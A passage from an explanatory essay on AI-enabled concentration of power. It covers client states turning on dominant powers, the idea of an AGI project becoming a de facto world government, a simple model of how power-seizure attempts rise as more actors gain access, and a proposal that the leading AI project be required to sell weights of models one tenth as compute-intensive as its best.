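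*The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), an essay on a history blog, explains that weaker states may go further than staying out and accept a dominant power, in the hope of surviving as clients with some independence. They can quickly turn against it if it stumbles. In the late seventh century BC, Egypt, Babylon, the Medes and the Persians turned on the Assyrian empire within about three decades, and it collapsed.

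This history suggests that even a dominant power may have to keep worrying about its client states, unless their armies and ministries depend on AI that it controls. Client states with their own copies of an open model would be in a better position, even if the model were somewhat weaker.

One actor might also become dominant without conquering anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI gradually becomes a de facto world government. This would require AI to improve itself extremely quickly. The paper also lists other outcomes, including one in which progress meets obstacles and competitors soon catch up. Wide access to older models would help followers catch up only if the lead stayed small enough for those models to be useful.

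80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes others are trying to seize power, some may try to seize it first. In the model, p would then rise with the number of actors. If p rose from 1% with five actors to 1.5% with fifty, the yearly chance of at least one success among the fifty would be 53%. Attempts to restrain one actor can also strengthen another. For example, government supervision could stop an AI company's leaders from seizing power but give officials the access they need to do so.

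Forethought suggests that governments could require the leading AI project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. This would keep rivals close to the leader without giving everybody its best model. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the models sold would be about ten months behind. If automated research made it grow tenfold every three months, they would be only three months behind. The rule would thus limit the leader's advantage in effective compute even when research speeds up. It would also add a few well-equipped rivals instead of fifty new actors that might try to concentrate power, although the buyers would have to protect the weights from theft. Governments would need to introduce the rule while they could still enforce it on the leading project.
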